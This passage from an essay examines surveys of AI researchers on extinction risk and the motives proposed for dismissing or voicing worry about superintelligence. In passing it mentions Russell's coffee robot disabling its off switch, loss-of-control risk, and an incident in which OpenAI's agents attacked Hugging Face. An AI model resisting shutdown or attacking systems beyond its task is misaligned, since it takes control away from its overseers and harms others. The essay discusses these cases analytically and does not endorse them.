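Several researchers objected to the 2023 AI Impacts survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some were suspicious of its funding. AI Impacts has taken money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and is known for worrying about AI. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will cause human extinction. Her team also publishes the questions and anonymised answers, which is a better safeguard because critics can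 check both.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that HLMI will be built. The second objection is fair for the question with five outcomes, but the direct questions about extinction don't require that assumption, and more people answered those with a probability of at least 10%.

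Asking about extinction at all may still suggest that it is a serious possibility. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be harder to sway because they are used to numbers, but nobody has tested this on them. Their 5% or 10% might therefore shrink a great deal if the question were introduced differently.

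Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who answered the survey and regretted it, complained that it did not say how extinction would happen. The version of the question about loss of control does give a broad cause, and respondents gave probabilities that were no lower.

Margaret Mitchell, then at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts does not invite people from the main AI ethics conferences. These researchers may well be less worried about extinction. But if they made up a tenth of the sample and all put the risk below 10%, the share putting it at 10% or more would fall only from the 2024 figure of 51% to 46%. Mitchell also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations. Senior researchers do reply less often, but their answers differ little from those of others.

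Grace's general defence was that it matters whether most AI researchers are concerned about extinction, and that at least one survey should ask them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she later accepted that her brief write-up of the 2022 round may have contributed to misunderstandings of the method. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully before they answer. He is probably right, and this is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement of the risk, but the answers can still show what researchers think.

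### How common dismissal is

None of these teams asked directly whether anybody needs to work on the safety problem. Of the 2024 respondents, 72% wanted safety research to have more priority, so at most 28% could be dismissing it in general. The true share is probably much lower, since the 28% includes people who were happy with the current level. In Field's much smaller sample, 17% thought safety work often wastes time.

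Dismissing superintelligence as too distant is more common. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, but at least 19% of all respondents agreed with this and also said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some of them were presumably thinking of nearer dangers.

Field reports that LeCun puts the chance of a catastrophe at effectively zero and that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Most others in the field fall between these two well-known researchers, and a good deal closer to LeCun. In 2023, 55% of researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

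Hubinger's figure of over 10% covers only extinction within ten years, while the survey question also included disempowerment and had no deadline, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 2024 median, though the two look close. According to the Los Angeles Times, Coxon said when he resigned from Anthropic that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These surveys can't confirm or refute his claim about their beliefs, because they reach too few people at the leading companies.

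## Explanations of why researchers dismiss the problem

Researchers who dismiss the safety problem usually say that they find the arguments for it weak, and many of them surely do. Their critics also suspect other causes, such as old disappointments, money, loyalty to the field and fear of looking foolish. Nobody can observe a motive directly, but a proposed cause should at least be more common among researchers who dismiss the problem than among those who don't. Ignorance fits Field's finding that people who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were less likely to dismiss the risk, but it can't explain LeCun's dismissal, because he has debated the subject with Russell in public.

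### Caution learned from the AI winters

In 2016 Nick Bostrom spoke at the main American AI conference, in Phoenix. Conitzer (2016) reports in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* that some of his fellow researchers complained on social media that the talk gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. On a panel afterwards, Oren Etzioni drew supportive laughter when he pointed out that the talk contained no data, though he admitted that the subject made this unavoidable.

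Conitzer traces this attitude to the AI winters. After the field's early promises failed and funders withdrew, researchers learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. Some began calling their work machine learning instead of AI. They won respect by finding better algorithms for established problems, not by speculating about the end of the century. They had also repeatedly seen a program solve a famous problem, such as chess, with a method that was little use for anything else. Researchers who have seen this will be slow to treat the next success as a step towards general intelligence.

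Ten years later Conitzer gave the same explanation for what he saw at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California. A young woman sat down next to him and, before saying anything else, asked when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. He and the other academics there disliked such speculation. He is a good witness to this dislike because he shared it, but his explanation of its cause is still only his impression of his colleagues.

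If the AI winters made researchers dismissive, those who have been in the field longest should be the most dismissive. The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives this some support, since respondents with at least 20 years in their area were slightly less worried than the rest. But age or seniority could explain the difference just as well.

Caution also explains why researchers might say nothing about superintelligence better than it explains why some dismiss it. A researcher who avoids unsupported predictions should be as reluctant to say that superintelligence is centuries away as to say that it is near. Yet Ng suggested hundreds or thousands of years, and the AI100 panel called superhuman robots probably impossible. Perhaps researchers became wary only of optimistic predictions, because rash optimism had cost the field money and rash pessimism had not. Even then, the theory doesn't fit Geoffrey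 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who kept working on neural networks through years when most of the field had given up on them, and who are now among the most worried.

### Careers, funding and regulation

An AI researcher who accepts that her work could be catastrophic invites review boards, regulation and perhaps a ban. In an earlier paper on AI risk scepticism, Yampolskiy argues that people whose salary, reputation and share options depend on AI will find the danger hard to accept. They may be sincere, since people are good at finding flaws in conclusions they dislike.

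He has one piece of direct evidence. After a paper described how someone might build a malevolent AI on purpose, some senior researchers contacted its authors, worried that the paper would affect funding for AI research. This shows that the researchers cared about funding, but not that they had talked themselves out of believing in the danger.

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, asked in 2018 whether companies might one day deliberately spread doubt about superintelligence, as tobacco companies had about the link between smoking and lung cancer. From the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that the science was unsettled in order to delay regulation. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with acid rain and global warming. Baum thought the method would work even better for superintelligence, because no experiment can settle the question in advance, companies could quote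 many sincere sceptics, and the people who know the technology best are the ones building it. He compared this last problem to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.

Baum found no such campaign in 2018. The clearest sign of politics he saw was that academics played down superintelligence to protect the field's reputation. He expected less of this during a boom, when AI's reputation hardly needs defending. He also cited a survey of 45 projects to build AGI, in which only two projects dismissed the risks.

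Since then the leading companies, unlike tobacco companies, have mostly warned the public about their own products. Baum had allowed that a company might express concern to look responsible and so escape regulation, much as oil companies advertise their care for the environment. He may be right, but if commercial interest can produce both denial and alarm, we can't use it to predict either until someone specifies which companies benefit from denial and which from alarm.

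The survey results also fit poorly with the theory that researchers dismiss the problem because of their salaries. Researchers in industry have more money at stake than academics, but in 2023 the two groups were about equally worried. Steven Pinker and Kevin Kelly, who have no careers in AI to protect, reached conclusions much like LeCun's.

### Defending the field against outsiders

Russell suspects that the AI100 panel's claim about impossibility came mainly from "tribalism", an instinct to close ranks when outsiders seem to attack AI. He finds it odd to defend a field by saying that it will never achieve its goals. He also cites as examples Etzioni's accusation of Luddism and Mark Zuckerberg's remark that anyone arguing against AI is arguing against safer cars. Russell answers that nuclear engineers who want to control a fission reaction are not against electricity, and that accidents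 such as Chernobyl reduced the nuclear industry's benefits far more than any warning did.

In the 2010s the best-known warnings came from outsiders, such as the philosopher Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Conitzer describes researchers' frustration at seeing a picture from *The Terminator* beside every other news story about AI. A scientist working to prevent car accidents may well take such stories as an insult. Yampolskiy lists dozens of insults that sceptics have used in return, including "technopanic" and "mental masturbation", which suggests that anger played some part in their dismissal of the problem.

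But Timnit Gebru and her co-authors dismiss the danger from superintelligence even though they attack the AI industry more harshly than Russell does, so they aren't dismissing it to defend AI. Some of the earliest warnings also came from people in the field, including Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

### The smoke-filled room

Researchers might also keep quiet because everyone else seems calm. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what their group thinks because each member hides their doubts.

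In the standard demonstration, published in 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent in the wall. They waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would leave to report it.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 times (75%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 times (38%) |
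| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 times (10%) |

If each of three students had acted as people did alone, the chance that at least one would report the smoke would have been

$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%.$$

The actual figure was 38%, so the presence of other people made a large difference. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Students who stayed in the room could have been hiding their alarm, or the others' calm could have convinced them that nothing was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky prefers the first explanation and thinks the students mainly feared looking foolish. But they tended to tell Latané and Darley afterwards that they had taken the smoke for something harmless, such as steam, which fits the second explanation better.

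Anonymous surveys should show more worry than public debate does if colleagues' calm changes only what AI researchers say, but they will miss the effect if it changes what researchers believe. Half of those surveyed in 2024 gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. That is more than a reader of the sceptics' articles would guess, so some researchers may have kept their worries private.

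A better test would ask researchers for their own estimate and for what they think their colleagues would estimate. Julian Michael and colleagues did something similar in their 2022 poll of language researchers and found large errors on several subjects. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues thought that simply making systems bigger would solve real-world problems. This confirms that AI researchers misjudge each other, but in that case they overestimated how bold their colleagues were.

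Bystanders do sometimes intervene. Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public fights in several countries, in which somebody usually stepped in, and was more likely to when more people were present. But a fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke from a vent could be steam, and the danger from superintelligence is at least as ambiguous as the smoke.

Pluralistic ignorance cannot explain the most outspoken sceptics. LeCun, for example, means what he says and is not hiding doubts to fit in. He may still have the same effect on a worried graduate student as the actors had on the subjects in the experiment.

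### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Yudkowsky built on this experiment in 2017, pointing out that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. People still leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that AI would never have an equivalent, because people could dispute every sign that AGI was close. After Deep Blue's victory, for example, people decided that chess was easier than they had thought. He concluded that anyone who waited for an agreed signal before starting safety work would start too late.

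He supported this with a story about a conference panel where most of the eminent speakers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one tentatively suggested a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and another tentatively suggested a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models reached about 90% on a standard set of these in 2019, roughly when the two years ended.

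Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's long-range confidence was not based on a real model of progress. That doesn't quite follow, because someone can be sure that Mars will not have a million inhabitants in 20 years without being able to name the least impressive thing that rockets will fail to do in two years. Still, the speakers' hesitation suggests that they knew less about the near future than their first answers implied.

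The events of 2023 to 2026 count partly against Yudkowsky's view that people would feel nervous about raising the alarm until very near the end. After the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in May 2023, researchers could hardly look foolish for mentioning the subject, at least outside the more sceptical university departments. By September 2026 several of the same people were calling for slower development. Yudkowsky was wrong about how long the embarrassment would last if superintelligence is still decades away, but if it arrives in the next few years, he can say that the embarrassment faded only near the end, as he had expected.

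His claim that no sign would settle the matter has held up better. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, people still disagreed about whether this was a loss of control or a badly run test, and President Trump called the warnings a hoax. But people rarely all agree about any danger, and they can act in time without a fire alarm. In 1987 governments agreed to limit ozone-damaging chemicals while manufacturers were still disputing the evidence.

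Conitzer observes that some AI researchers now say, when asked, that AI will surely surpass people in every cognitive task soon, yet they seem to live as before. Fear of embarrassment can't be stopping them from acting, since they state the belief openly. They may not know what they could usefully do.

### The same questions about the worried

People who warn about superintelligence also have financial interests and social ties that could bias them. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), AI safety is an insular community with its own terminology and overlapping funders, and it developed mainly outside universities. A researcher who depends on grants for preventing extinction has a financial reason not to conclude that extinction is very unlikely. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety research isn't much of a money-making scheme, because humanity would be better off if the problem proved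 easy and all the safety researchers lost their jobs. But that benefit to humanity doesn't remove the researchers' own incentive to keep their jobs.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this community's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions in 2024. They found, according to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), that close networks and shared jargon helped a fairly small group to influence policy, but that its members relied heavily on trust and reputation and risked all thinking alike. Agreement among people who learned the case for danger from the same few books and check their estimates against each other's is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately. The community's separation from other critics of AI probably makes this worse. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*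 (2025) describes safety and ethics researchers as working in silos, with shared terms but different motives. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, however, told Scientific American that opinions within her organisation varied more than people think.

Self-selection would produce agreement even without social pressure. Suppose 1,000 people read the arguments, 50 find them convincing, and those 50 become safety researchers. A poll of safety researchers would then find that 100% are worried, although the arguments convinced only 5% of readers. Self-selection also affects the rest of the field, since someone who thinks AI research will end in disaster is less likely to go into it.

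*Whose Safety?* cites Gebru and Émile Torres, who connect the movement's ideas to the eugenics tradition. If they are right, this history is a good reason to examine whose interests the movement considers, but it has no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off.

Companies may gain from claims that their products are dangerously powerful. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", and that new laws have concentrated on speculative future systems. The laws may well have this focus, but that doesn't prove anyone intended it. Conitzer accepts that companies about to sell shares deserve scepticism, and wonders whether any company would market a product by how much damage it can do. Some might, since a system that can break into computers can also defend them. But withholding a finished model,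 as OpenAI did in September, would be expensive as a marketing strategy.

None of this explains why worry is so common outside the safety community. Most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys do not work on safety, yet many of them are worried. Turing was worried in 1951, before there was any funding for work on AI safety.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio both said they had changed their minds about the danger.

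Hinton used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. While looking for ways to run neural networks on low-power, more brain-like analogue hardware at Google, he came to think that digital machines had a decisive advantage. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost at once, whereas people have to explain things to each other slowly. He was also struck that a language model with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain knew far more facts than any person. This argument is weaker, since the model had also read far more than any person could. He left Google in May 2023, aged 75, to talk about the risks without considering the effect on the company.

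Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but after ChatGPT he thought it might take only a few years. He has said that he knew about the arguments for danger well before then but had not paid them enough attention, partly because researchers like to feel that their work is good for the world. He says that worry about the future of his children and grandson helped change his mind.

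Bengio's account is some of the best evidence that comfort and pride can keep a researcher from taking the problem seriously, because he is describing himself. But he is relying on memory, and people who change their minds tend to judge their old opinions harshly. Both men had set the danger aside largely because it seemed distant, and they first began to reconsider when it seemed closer. Neither had built his career in the AI safety community or depended on its grants.

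Both were also famous and secure enough to risk looking foolish, which a younger researcher might not be. LeCun saw the same systems and did not change his mind, so the evidence alone can't explain why the other two changed theirs. In 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which had a stake in the answer, but he also had a long-standing technical reason to think that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

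Newspapers are more likely to report that a pioneer has become frightened than that one has stayed calm. The share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while Hinton and Bengio were becoming worried.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for support for tools to pace AI development. Many people at these companies own shares in them, and slower development could reduce the value of those shares. If employees followed only their financial interests, they would probably have opposed or ignored the letter.

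A more elaborate theory of self-interest can explain why these employees signed the letter. Rules that slow everyone down may protect the companies that are already ahead, and asking for tools to pace development does not commit anyone to using them. Signing is also less risky when a thousand colleagues sign too, so some employees may have been waiting for others to speak first. The letter shows that people with a financial stake in AI can still want a way to slow it down, but it does not show what the typical employee thinks, because those who disagreed could decline to sign.

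### When a motive matters

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write that they can't in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive, although their introduction promises to reveal critics' motivations. They are right not to say, because people can check an argument's reasons without knowing the motives of whoever made it. On the assumptions given, Russell's coffee robot is more likely to succeed if it disables its off switch, and this is true regardless of who pays Russell. LeCun's reply that engineers would build in safeguards can be checked in the same way.

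Testimony is different because the listener has to rely on the speaker. When an employee says her company's unreleased models are dangerous, outsiders can't check, so they have to ask how likely she would be to say it if it were false.

Suppose someone puts the chance of danger at 20% before hearing from an insider. An insider with no stake would give a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. A second insider gains from warnings, and half the time she gives one regardless of what she believes. A third would lose by speaking, and half the time he keeps quiet regardless of what he believes. The rest of the time, both behave like the first. The table gives the probability of danger the listener should end up with.

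| Insider | After a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 50% | 6% |
| Gains from warnings | 27% | 6% |
| Loses by warning | 50% | 14% |

A motive makes a response weaker evidence only if the response serves that motive. If someone profits from giving a warning, her warning is weaker evidence of danger, but her silence is as informative as anyone's. A warning is not weakened when the speaker stands to lose by giving it, though that person's silence is much less reassuring. Even the weakest warning in the table raises the probability of danger. If the second insider always gave a warning, the probability would stay at 20% rather than fall. Listeners are therefore wrong to treat a warning as evidence of safety because the speaker profits from it.

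Most people in this debate have motives both to warn of the danger and to dismiss it. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe may attract investors but also regulators, and a professor who dismisses it may protect her field's reputation but lose a grant for safety research. Listeners can rarely tell which motive is stronger, but they can rely less on testimony, for example by having independent evaluators test unreleased models and publish the results.
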